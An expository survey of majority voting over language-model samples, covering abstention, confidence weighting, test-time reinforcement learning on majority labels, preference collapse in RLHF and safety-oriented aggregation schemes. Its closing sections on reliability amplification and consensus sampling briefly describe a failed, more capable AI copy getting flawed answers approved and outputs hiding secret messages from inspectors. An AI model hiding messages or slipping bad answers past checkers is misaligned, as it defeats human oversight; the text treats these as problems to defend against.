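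Repeated samples from one model are usually more like analysts who share a clue than analysts who each have a different one. Ten samples that each give 1612 a 70% probability rely on the same records, so their agreement is no reason to raise the figure. Runs that search the web separately may find different evidence, which would justify some extremizing (moving the combined probability closer to 0% or 100%).

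A record of overly cautious forecasts can also justify extremizing. Raising the odds to the power $d = \sqrt{3}$ turns a forecast of 70% into 81%. This lowers the average squared error only if events given a 70% chance happen more than about 76% of the time. The forecasts in *AIA Forecaster* were too cautious in this way. Raising the odds from the linear average to the same power improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a larger gain than from averaging ten forecasts. On any single question, extremizing increases the error if the forecast was on the wrong side of 50%.

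### "I don't know" as a candidate

A model may also decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. If the program counts "I don't know" as one more candidate in the vote, a wrong answer can beat it even when fewer than half of the samples gave that answer.

Suppose 45% of a model's samples give the same wrong date for a painter, 30% answer "I don't know" and 25% answer "the records disagree". If the program counts these as three candidates, a vote over 101 samples returns the wrong date about 96% of the time. If it counts both expressions of doubt as one candidate, that candidate has 55% of the samples, and the wrong date wins 16% of the time. These figures are calculations, because experiments that count "I don't know" as a candidate are hard to find.

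Abstentions can be hard to recognise because their wording varies. *Know Your Limits* (2024) lists five types of wording, which include refusing to help, disputing the question and setting out several views without choosing one. It also describes partial abstention, as in "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be...". A program that extracts only the answer from such a reply counts it as a full vote for that answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025) uses a language model to decide whether a reply is an abstention, because searching for fixed phrases would miss many abstentions.

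Whether to abstain should depend on the cost of an error, which a vote ignores. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trains models with a score of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. An answer that has a probability $p$ of being correct then earns $p - \lambda(1-p)$ on average, which is positive only if

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses three, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. If the model gives an answer a probability of 60%, and that probability is accurate, the answer would lose 0.6 points on average but still win nearly every vote over a large number of samples.

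The number of abstentions also depends on the prompt. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) examined two-option questions on which models chose "Unknown" when the prompt offered it. When the researchers removed that option, the models got about 66% of these questions right, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper treats the abstentions as a bias, since the models could often answer correctly. But at 66% accuracy, abstaining is the better choice if the penalty for an error is more than about twice the reward for a correct answer.

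A system can abstain when the samples disagree too much, instead of counting "I don't know" as one of the answers in the vote. The code-writing system in *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2026) groups sampled programs that produce the same outputs on a set of tests. It declines the task if no group contains a large enough share of the samples.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared majority voting with answering only when all runs agree, using models that work through a task in several steps. A majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. Requiring all three runs to agree raised it by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but they then answered only 54% to 62% of the questions. The skipped questions were probably harder than the rest, so the gain doesn't mean that the models got better at answering any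 question. Bahuguna found that agreement barely distinguished right from wrong answers on hard science questions.

### How weights can sink a hedged answer

In a weighted vote, a sample that expresses doubt counts for less. In a large vote, however, the weights only help to choose the winner, and the result doesn't show the doubt. The weights can also make a hedged answer lose to a less common one.

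A weighted vote over many samples returns the answer with the largest product of probability and average weight, which *CITE* (2026) calls the "weighted unique mode". If 60% of samples say "probably 1612" with an average weight of 0.5, and 40% say "1614" with an average weight of 0.9, the vote returns 1614. With this split, the hedged answer loses whenever its average weight is less than two-thirds of the other answer's.

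Weighting votes by stated confidence can change which answer wins, even with a simple scale. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) gave samples marked "very confident" a weight of 3, "moderately confident" 2 and "uncertain" 1. If nine of 16 samples gave the same answer but were all uncertain, four very confident samples with a different answer would outvote them by 12 to 9. On eight classification tasks with GPT-4.1 nano, these weights improved on a plain vote, and a numerical score from 0 to 10 did better than the weights. On the numerical scale, however, a reply of "I don't know" with a confidence of 0 adds nothing to the total for "I don't know".

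Whether such weights help depends on how confidence varies among answers to the same question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* gives the example of a model that states 95% confidence on every easy question and 5% on every hard one, and is right exactly that often. The model is perfectly calibrated, but all its samples for a given question have equal weights, so the weighted vote gives the same result as an unweighted one.

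In that paper's experiments, the best-calibrated measure of confidence, the model's rating of its own answer as 0 or 1, was the least useful as a weight. A plain vote needed only 11.1 samples on average to match ten samples weighted this way. It needed 18.6 to match ten weighted by the most useful measure, the probability the model gave to a rating of 1. Even this measure scored a right answer above a wrong answer to the same question only 62% of the time, where chance would give 50%. In Althoubi's later comparison, no alternative reliably beat the plain vote, so the benefit of confidence weights seems to vary with the model and the test.

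Ratings from a reward model create a more direct problem, because many reward models give hedged answers lower scores. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on questions about mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers and stated others directly. A good reward model may score a correct answer higher when it is direct, but it should score a wrong answer higher when it is hedged. All five gave wrong answers higher scores when they were direct. When the correct answer was the hedged one, their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%.

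Fein and colleagues reduced this bias by finding and removing the direction in each reward model's internal activity that corresponded to hedging. Afterwards, the models preferred direct answers on questions they had judged correctly and hedged answers on questions they had judged wrongly. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%. The researchers didn't use the ratings in a weighted vote, but a vote weighted by the original ratings would also favour a confident error over a hedged correct answer.

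Some penalties for hedging are deliberate. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, allows more vague phrases in longer descriptions and multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each phrase over the limit. This stops a model from hedging everything to avoid being marked wrong. But five excess hedges cut the reward to 61% of its original value. If votes were weighted by the same penalty, an answer with a probability of 0.6 and five excess hedges would narrowly lose to an unhedged answer with a probability of 0.4.

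### How well repeated samples measure doubt

The confidence a model states in its own answer is often too high. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled three open models ten times per question on mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and wrong answers also came with high confidence. Taking the mode of a model's stated confidences would mostly return one of the numbers it habitually gives.

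Extra training can teach a model to express in each response the uncertainty that otherwise shows up as disagreement between samples. In one study, researchers sampled a model 50 times per question and trained it to state a confidence halfway between its success rate on that question and 100% if the response was correct, or 0% if it was wrong. If 60% of the samples were right, the target was 80% for correct responses and 30% for wrong ones. This training improved calibration with all five reinforcement learning methods they tried afterwards.

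Without such training, a program has to use the stated confidence, the vote share or a combination of the two. Researchers often judge a measure of confidence by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless measure has an AUROC of 50% and a perfect one has 100%. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a measure can do well even if all its scores are far too high.

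The vote share did better than stated confidence on older models. On grade-school mathematics, Nan and colleagues measured an AUROC of 82% for GPT-4o's vote share and 66% for its stated confidence. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 89% and 64%.

For models that reason at length, the order is usually reversed. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. It estimated uncertainty in three ways: the vote share, the average confidence stated in the samples that gave the winning answer, and the average of these two figures.

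| Measure | Samples | Mathematics | Science and related subjects | Humanities and other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 71.3% | 73.8% | 68.5% |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 81.4% | 78.3% | 72.6% |
| Vote share | 2 | 70.6% | 66.6% | 63.3% |
| Vote share | 8 | 79.4% | 75.5% | 71.3% |
| Both combined | 2 | 84.2% | 80.2% | 74.9% |
| Both combined | 8 | 88.4% | 82.0% | 77.0% |

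Combining vote share and stated confidence over two samples did better than using either measure alone over eight. This is partly because two samples can only give a vote share of 50% or 100%, which leaves most questions tied, and stated confidence ranks the tied questions. Disagreement between the two samples is also informative, because at most one of two different answers can be right. The exact weighting hardly mattered as long as both measures had some influence.

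Stated confidence did worse than the vote share on some tests. On law questions, with eight samples, the vote share had an AUROC of 66.8%, compared with 59.4% for stated confidence. The vote share also did better on competition mathematics, although that test had only 60 problems.

Del and colleagues suggest that a model reasoning at length may already generate and reject alternatives that would otherwise appear in separate samples. In a test with one model and equal amounts of generated text, the vote share was a weaker measure with long reasoning than with short reasoning.

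Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found less benefit from combining stated confidence with agreement between samples. They asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 99 trivia questions. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 96% and 94% respectively, while agreement with three further samples had 77% and 79%. Averaging the two measures gave no statistically reliable improvement. The models made only 17 errors between them, so the study could have missed a moderate gain. For six of those errors, all three further samples repeated the wrong answer.

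Stated confidence also depends on the wording of the request. When Meyer and colleagues asked for confidence in the same answers using equivalent wordings, the stated confidence crossed an 80% threshold for between 4% and 9% of the answers. Repeating one prompt wouldn't reveal this, just as it doesn't reveal the effect of wording on a judge's scores.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) is the broadest comparison. It compares 24 methods that need only a model's text output, using four models and four sets of questions. No method was best in every case, but those that combined several signals generally did well.

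On the three sets with free-text answers, they compared using one stated confidence with using five. With five, the program grouped answers that had the same meaning, averaged the stated confidence for each group, and returned the answer with the highest average. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

| How the model expressed its confidence | AUROC, one sample | AUROC, five samples | Calibration error, one sample | Calibration error, five samples |
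|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number after reasoning | 72.2% | 80.8% | 23.5 | 12.1 |
| A number for each of two answers | 74.6% | 82.0% | 21.0 | 11.9 |
| Probabilities for several answers and "none of the above" | 77.1% | 82.5% | 14.1 | 8.6 |
| Words such as "I am not very sure", converted to numbers | 69.8% | 79.0% | 25.4 | 14.6 |

Repeated sampling helped with every format. Verbal hedges were the weakest format, probably because the same phrase doesn't always express the same degree of doubt. The main exceptions were in CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. These questions were easy for the stronger models, and GPT-5-mini got about 95% of them right. When it gave one confidence number after reasoning, repeated sampling raised its calibration error from 1.0 to 10.8 points. Wang and Zhang suggest that its confidence numbers were already accurate before averaging and that a few inconsistent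 samples pulled the average too low.

The five samples improved the answers much less than they improved the estimates of uncertainty. Average accuracy rose by only 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points, while AUROC rose by 5 to 9 points and the calibration error fell by more than a third. In these tests, a program that returned only the winning answer would have lost most of the benefit of sampling.

That estimate can also be a summary of the answers the model might give. In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that answers a question about the main city of France with "I'm 75% sure that it's Paris", then adds that it could also be Toulouse or Marseille. They tested whether such a summary was faithful by giving a second model either the summary or 50 sampled answers and asking it to fill in a missing word in a new answer. If the summary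 is faithful, the second model's predictions are about the same in both cases.

Even advanced reasoning models were poor at describing the spread of their own answers when asked directly. They summarised it faithfully when a program first sampled their answers and gave them the samples.

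## Votes used as training targets

Voting on a model's sampled answers does not change the model, so a program can still sample the full spread of answers afterward. If developers train the model on the winning answers, those answers become more likely in every later sample, including samples that nobody puts to a vote.

### Test-time reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. For mathematics, the reward usually comes from an answer key. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used a majority vote in place of the key. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on the questions of a test without the correct answers:

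1. The model answers a question 64 times.
2. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most common one as the label.
3. Each sample earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, using 32 of the samples to save computation, so that rewarded outputs become more likely and the others less likely.
5. The adjusted model answers the questions again, and the program takes a new vote.

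Using majority votes as training targets raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's single samples from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, the same model's accuracy fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%.

### How a majority reinforces itself

A simple calculation shows what the loop does to one question considered alone. Assume that the vote is large enough to return the mode, $m$, every time. Assume also that the model turns a score for each answer into a probability, by the same formula it uses for tokens. The average reward is then $p_m$, the probability of the mode. If training moves the scores in the direction that raises the average reward fastest, the mode's odds against any rival answer $b$ change at the rate

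$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_m}{p_b} = p_m\,(1 - p_m + p_b)$$

The right-hand side is always positive, so the mode's lead over every other answer keeps growing. The next vote returns the same answer, and that answer's probability tends to one.

This calculation is the same whether or not the answer is correct. For example, a model might give a wrong answer 45% of the time, the right one 35% and various others 20%. If each round of training multiplied the leading answer's odds by 1.5, the wrong answer would reach a probability of 98% after ten rounds.

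With a limited number of samples, the second most likely answer can also become the most likely one. If a model gives one answer 52% of the time and another 48% of the time, a majority vote over 63 samples picks the less likely answer more than a third of the time. Rewarding that answer makes it more likely, and a few such votes in a row can put it ahead permanently.

Many training programs also adjust each reward by comparing it with the others for the same question. They subtract the group's mean reward and divide by its standard deviation. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, worked out the consequences for majority rewards. If the vote share is $v$, the mean reward is $v$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{v(1-v)}$. A sample that agrees with the majority therefore has an adjusted reward of

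$$\frac{1-v}{\sqrt{v(1-v)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-v}{v}}$$

and a sample that disagrees has

$$\frac{0-v}{\sqrt{v(1-v)}} = -\sqrt{\frac{v}{1-v}}$$

| Vote share | Each agreeing sample | Each dissenting sample |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 75% | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 87.5% | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 99% | 0.10 | −9.95 |

As more samples agree, the penalty for each dissenting sample grows without limit and the reward for agreeing approaches zero. Chen and colleagues argue that this suppresses exploration and drives the model towards a single answer.

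As agreement grows, each dissenter's penalty rises, but there are fewer dissenters. Their combined penalty, divided by the size of the group, is $\sqrt{v(1-v)}$, which falls from 0.50 at an even split to 0.10 at 99% agreement. Without the division by the standard deviation, it would fall from 0.25 to 0.01, so the adjustment makes the combined penalty shrink more slowly. Small groups also limit the penalty for each dissenter. With the eight samples per question that Chen and colleagues used, a lone dissenter gets −2.65. Once all eight agree, every adjusted reward is zero and the question has no further effect on training.

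The JURY-RL training method uses the vote only to choose a candidate answer. Software then tries to prove that answer correct in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and the samples that gave that answer earn a reward only if the proof succeeds. If the proof fails, a fallback rule slightly penalises the leading answer and favours the more popular of the others.

Chen and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on nine sets of questions. Average accuracy rose from 24.0% before training to 32.6% with majority rewards, 35.4% with JURY-RL and 35.6% with an answer key. Rewarding the majority even after a failed proof gave only 28.3%. The number of different answers per problem fell quickly with majority rewards, whereas JURY-RL kept it high.

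### Rising agreement and falling accuracy

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 fell to zero during training, while the winning answers' share of the vote rose steadily towards 100%. Nearly all the winning answers were wrong from the start.

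The model's accuracy began at 0.8%, so it had little to lose. Training collapsed on this combination under all four methods in the study, including one that rewards confidence instead of agreement. The case better supports the claim that vote share can rise during useless training than the claim that majority rewards ruin capable models.

In the same results, majority rewards did more harm on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, where they cut this model's accuracy from 39.5% to 10.9%. Across five models and six sets of questions, majority rewards raised accuracy in 23 of the 30 combinations, lowered it in four and led to collapse in three. The largest model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, improved on all six sets.

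Wang and colleagues distinguish two ways a majority label can be wrong. The model's most likely answer may be wrong, or the vote may miss that answer by chance. More samples reduce only the second kind of error. In a test with 16, 32 and 64 samples per question, larger votes made training steadier. They also designed a method that updates the model more cautiously when the vote is close. It matched or beat the best of the other methods in 24 of the 30 combinations tested. However, it still collapsed on AIME 2025 with both models for which plain majority rewards had collapsed.

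An average score can hide losses on individual problems. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Lin, Kuai and colleagues tracked each problem separately through training. They counted a problem as degraded if the model went from solving it to getting it wrong, and as learned if the model gained the ability to solve it. The table shows their results for MATH-500.

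| Model | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after | Problems degraded | Problems learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.9% | 52.1% | 53.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.2% | 81.0% | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.9% | 89.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Overall, 21.6% of problems degraded and 0.7% were new successes. The averages rose because the models became more consistent on problems they could already solve some of the time. Bahuguna found a similar pattern for ordinary votes on hard science questions, with many modest losses and fewer, larger gains. A user can avoid the losses from ordinary voting by taking a single sample, but can't avoid the losses from training that way.

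The damage occurred mostly in the weakest model. Qwen3-4B was hardly affected, because the correct answer already led the vote on about three-quarters of its problems.

On the problems Llama ended up getting wrong, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes at the start of training and almost none by the final third. Some of these correct answers must have started as the model's most likely answer and lost their lead during training, through unlucky votes or the effects of training on other problems.

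Lin and colleagues call the early period, when correct answers can still win, the "Correct-Answer Extinction Window". The winning answer changes often between votes during this period and then settles. A program can detect these changes without knowing the correct answers. Their method reduces the reward while the winner keeps changing, gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the samples, and often skips problems whose vote was once contested but has since settled. For Llama, the method cut the share of degraded problems from 60.2% to 28.0% and raised average accuracy across four problem sets from 24.1% to 29.2%.

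Other researchers change how samples become rewards. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a majority reward can't contain more information about correctness than the samples do, and argues for using their whole distribution. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards the leading answer only when agreement is strong, and also uses negative labels to rule answers out. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses outside tools to correct popular wrong answers, which works only when a tool can check the answer.

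### Why wrong majorities often do little harm

Test-time reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 64-sample vote on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%. If training only pushed the model towards the answer that first led the vote on each question, the trained model could not have beaten the original model's vote. Wilson, Huang and Huang explain the gain in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026) by looking at how questions affect one another.

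A training step combines the updates from many questions and applies them to one shared set of weights. Wilson and colleagues found that with 64 or more questions per step, a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own question. Wrong labels matter mainly if many of them push the weights in the same direction.

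The size of the combined push depends on how closely the separate pushes align. The sum of 256 equal pushes is 256 times as long as one push if they all point the same way, but only about 16 times as long if their directions are unrelated, because its length then grows with the square root of their number. Pushes from correct labels share a direction, so in a large batch they can outweigh pushes from wrong labels that don't.

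To test this, Wilson and colleagues took the same sampled responses and calculated the change in weights twice, once with rewards from the correct answers and once with majority rewards. They compared the directions by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. Even two sets of questions with correct rewards had a cosine of only 0.37 to 0.84, since much of each change is specific to the questions. After a correction for this, the cosine between majority and correct rewards was between 0.997 and 1.013 for all five models. (Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.)

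In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority was wrong on 76 questions. The calculated change in weights still improved the model's expected accuracy on 82% of them.

The researchers then deliberately made some correct rewards wrong. In one version they chose the errors at random. In the other they marked the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right, which favours short responses on every question. The table gives the corrected cosine with the change that correct rewards would produce.

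| Share of rewards that are wrong | Errors chosen at random | Errors chosen by length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random errors in the rewards don't change the average direction of training. If each reward $r$ of 0 or 1 flips with probability $\varepsilon$, its average becomes $(1-2\varepsilon)r + \varepsilon$. Subtracting the group's mean removes the added constant, so the average change in weights is the same as without errors, multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$. With 30% of the rewards flipped, training still goes the right way on average, at 40% of the speed.

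Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each kind of reward, using 256 questions and 16 responses per question at each step. After 20 steps, they tested both versions on MATH-500, which was almost entirely separate from the training questions. Majority rewards raised single-sample accuracy by 23.7 percentage points, and correct rewards raised it by 26.2. But the accuracy of the 64-sample vote rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with majority rewards, and to 84.5% with correct rewards.

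Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest MATH-500 problems. Training with majority rewards corrected 13 of these, about three times as many as drawing fresh samples from the unchanged model would. The model hadn't trained on these problems, so the improvement must have come from training on other questions.

The close match in direction was measured only on questions that had both right and wrong responses, 164 of the 256 in Qwen3-4B-Base's first batch. This excludes questions the model always gets wrong, where a majority reward can only favour a wrong answer. The training was also short, and errors from successive steps added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

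Wilson and colleagues expect majority rewards to fail when many questions share a misconception, or when a model returns to the same questions until the errors accumulate. The second condition fits the collapse on AIME 2025, where the model went through 30 problems up to 240 times. Wilson and colleagues trained for only 20 steps, on about 5,000 questions from a collection of 29,000. But the AIME experiment also used a weaker model and much harder problems, so the comparison doesn't prove that repetition caused the collapse.

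### What this implies for preferences and doubt

The experiments on majority rewards used questions with one right answer. They didn't test preferences, random choices or hedged answers, so what might happen to those can only be inferred from the results and the mechanism.

If a model simulating a town's residents answered "library" 60% of the time and "pool" 40%, a majority vote over many samples would make "library" the label. Repeated training on that question should then push "library" towards 100%, and single samples would no longer show that some residents want a pool. Training might also bias a model that starts out simulating a fair coin exactly. The first vote would come out heads or tails by chance, the reward would make that side more likely, and later votes would tend to repeat it.

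Wilson's explanation gives a reason to expect preferences to have wider effects than arithmetic mistakes. If the majority answers to a survey tend to reflect the same political outlook, the rewards may push the weights in the same direction. A large batch would then strengthen the push instead of cancelling it, and the model might lean further towards that outlook on questions outside the survey.

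When the model is unsure of a fact, the effect on hedging would depend largely on how the program reads the answers. If it extracts only "1612" from both "1612" and "probably 1612", the two earn the same reward, so training doesn't directly favor keeping or dropping the hedge. But samples that say 1614 would become rarer. The vote share for 1612 could approach 100% without any new evidence about the date, and would then no longer be a useful sign of doubt.

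Jang and colleagues measured a loss of randomness across the stages of ordinary training. Those stages didn't use majority rewards, so the result can't show how much more randomness would be lost by rewarding majority answers.

### Majority labels from people

Developers have also long used votes to label training data. Several people label the same item, such as an online comment that may be hateful, and a program keeps only the label most of them chose. The model then learns from data that doesn't show where they disagreed.

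Suppose a comment is about a group that makes up 20% of the annotators. In that group, 80% consider the comment hateful, compared with 20% of everyone else, so 32% of all annotators would call it hateful. If five random annotators label each of many similar comments and the majority decides, only 19% of the comments get the label "hateful". A model that learned these labels perfectly would understate the share of all annotators who consider such comments hateful, and greatly understate the share among the people the comments target.

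Keeping every label would restore the 32%. To restore the 80%, the developer would also need to know which group each label came from.

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on data labelling from 2020 to 2025. It cites research showing that annotators are much more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group. It also describes Jury Learning, a system that lets a developer choose the mix of people whose judgments a model should predict. Changing the mix altered 14% of the system's decisions about whether a text was toxic.

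Munir and colleagues conclude from such studies that majority voting silences minority judgments and typically favours a Western, white and male perspective. They add that common measures of data quality make this worse by rewarding agreement, which encourages developers to remove annotators or labels that differ from the rest.

There is strong evidence that the choice of annotators can change a label, but weaker evidence on how often majority labels harm a particular group. The review gathers themes and examples but doesn't estimate an overall rate. Its search terms also included "epistemic justice" and "pluralis*", which may have brought in more critics of majority labels than defenders. Some minority labels are mistakes, which a vote rightly removes.

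One alternative is to train on the proportions of labels, which brought models closer to human judgments in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*. Another is to let annotators discuss their reasons. Munir and colleagues cite work in conflict zones where disagreement over hate speech reached 71% and local experts needed to discuss the context that a single label leaves out.

### Preference collapse without a vote

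Training can also erase a minority's preferences without majority voting. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme case "preference collapse" and trace it to the objective used in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The usual goal is to find the distribution of responses $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

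Here $r(y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the distribution before this stage of training. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far training has moved the distribution from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. The best distribution is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$.

Now let a share $s$ of people prefer the first of two responses, and let the reward model represent this exactly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two scores then differ by $\log\frac{s}{1-s}$, and the trained model's odds are

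$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} \left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Slocum and colleagues made this calculation with $1/\beta$ as the power. If people split 60–40 and the original model split evenly, a $\beta$ of 0.1 turns the split into 98–2. As $\beta$ approaches zero, even a 51–49 preference becomes 100–0.

Setting $\beta$ to 1 removes the exaggeration but keeps any bias in the original model, even if the reward model is perfect. If the original model gave the majority's response only 10% of the time, training would raise the figure to 14%, far short of 60%. Stopping the training early doesn't fully solve the problem, because training still moves the model toward the wrong distribution.

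Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a bonus of $-\log \pi(y)$, which is larger for less likely responses. The goal becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y) - \log \pi(y)] = \log Z - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, q)$$

where $q(y) = e^{r(y)}/Z$ and $Z$ is the sum of $e^{r(y)}$ over all responses. The right-hand side is largest when $\pi$ equals $q$. In the example, $q$ is exactly 60–40, whatever the original model did. The researchers call this preference matching.

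One version applies the idea only to responses that resemble natural language. Compared with standard training, it reduced the divergence between the model and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Both models are small and old, and a sizeable divergence remained.

The test measured how closely the language model matched the reward model's preferences, which may differ from people's. If a developer takes a majority vote on each pair of responses before training the reward model, as in the proposal for finding a Condorcet winner, the training data will record a 60–40 split as unanimous. Preference matching would then reproduce that false unanimity.

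## Combining samples without losing the spread

A developer who wants varied answers could skip the vote and return a single sample. This keeps the model's proportions exactly, but it also keeps the rare mistakes that a vote would have removed.

Suppose an app chooses dinner for someone with a peanut allergy, and the model suggests pasta in 57% of samples, curry in 38% and a dish with peanut sauce in 5%. Using a single sample would serve peanuts one day in 20. A vote over 15 samples would serve them less than once in 10,000 days, but it would also cut curry from 38% of dinners to about 22%, and a much larger vote would serve pasta every night. Other ways of combining samples can remove the peanut dish while preserving the variety between pasta and curry.

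### Redundancy when many answers are acceptable

Engineers protect important calculations by running them three times and taking the majority result. If each run independently fails 1% of the time, at least two of the three fail about 0.03% of the time. The method works because all successful runs give the same result.

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked how to get similar protection for AI systems that can behave acceptably in many different ways. He called the task reliability amplification, which means using a system that usually behaves well to build one that is about as capable but fails much less often.

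In one example, a system picks at random among 100 possible answers, 99 of them good and one bad. Two working copies of the system will almost always give different answers, so comparing their answers doesn't confirm either one. Because all 100 answers are equally likely, a majority vote with random tie-breaks returns the bad one 1% of the time, however many samples it counts. If the copies can't tell good answers from bad ones, no way of combining their answers gets the error rate below 1%.

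Christiano's alternative uses approval voting. Three copies of the system discuss the question, and each proposes an answer. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and a program picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

Suppose working copies always recognise good answers. If one of the three copies has failed, the two good proposals get at least two approvals each, and the bad one gets at most one. The procedure therefore goes wrong only if at least two copies fail, which lowers the error rate from 1% to 0.03%. In practice, copies would recognise good answers less reliably, but Christiano hoped that any real advantage over chance would reduce the error, and that repeating the procedure would reduce it further.

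The random pick also preserves the spread, as long as the program keeps duplicate proposals. If the model splits 60–40 between two good answers and 15 copies make proposals, picking one approved proposal at random keeps the split at 60–40. Merging identical proposals first would make it 50–50.

A failed copy can still influence which good answer wins by approving one and rejecting another. If it is much more capable than the working copies, they may also approve a bad answer from it because they can't see the flaw. The scheme also assumes that failures are rare on every question. When a question misleads most of the copies, they will approve one another's bad answers.

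A series of linked decisions is harder. Once the group has adopted one copy's first move, only that copy may have the plan behind it, so the others can't take over if that copy fails later. Christiano concluded that the copies would need to agree on a plan as well as on each action.

### Consensus sampling

Approval voting depends on voters who can recognise a bad answer. Some harmful outputs, such as a picture with a secret message hidden in its pixels, look harmless to any inspector. For such cases, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose a method that compares the probabilities several models give to an output, without examining its content.

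The user has $k$ models and presumes that at least $s$ of them are safe, without knowing which. The user also sets a maximum number of rounds, $R$. A program then follows these steps:

1. It picks one of the $k$ models at random and draws an output $y$ from it. This is the same as drawing from the average of the models' distributions.
2. It finds the probability that each model gives to $y$ and sorts these from lowest, $p_{(1)}(y)$, to highest, $p_{(k)}(y)$.
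3. It accepts $y$ with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest values divided by the average of all $k$:

$$\frac{\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_{(i)}(y)}$$

4. If it rejects $y$, it starts again with a new draw. After $R$ rejections it abstains.

An output that only one model is likely to produce has little chance of being accepted. Suppose we have three models and assume that two of them are safe. The first gives answers A and B a probability of 0.5 each, the second gives them 0.4 and 0.6, and the third always answers C.

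| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of all three | Average of the lowest two | Chance of acceptance if drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 67% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 68% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0% |

In each round the program returns A with probability 0.20 and B with probability 0.25, so it returns an output in 45% of rounds. Accepted outputs are about 44% A and 56% B, close to the first two models' average of 45% and 55%, and C never appears. Five rounds all fail with probability $0.55^5$, or about 5%. A majority vote with one sample from each model and random tie-breaks would return C 17% of the time.

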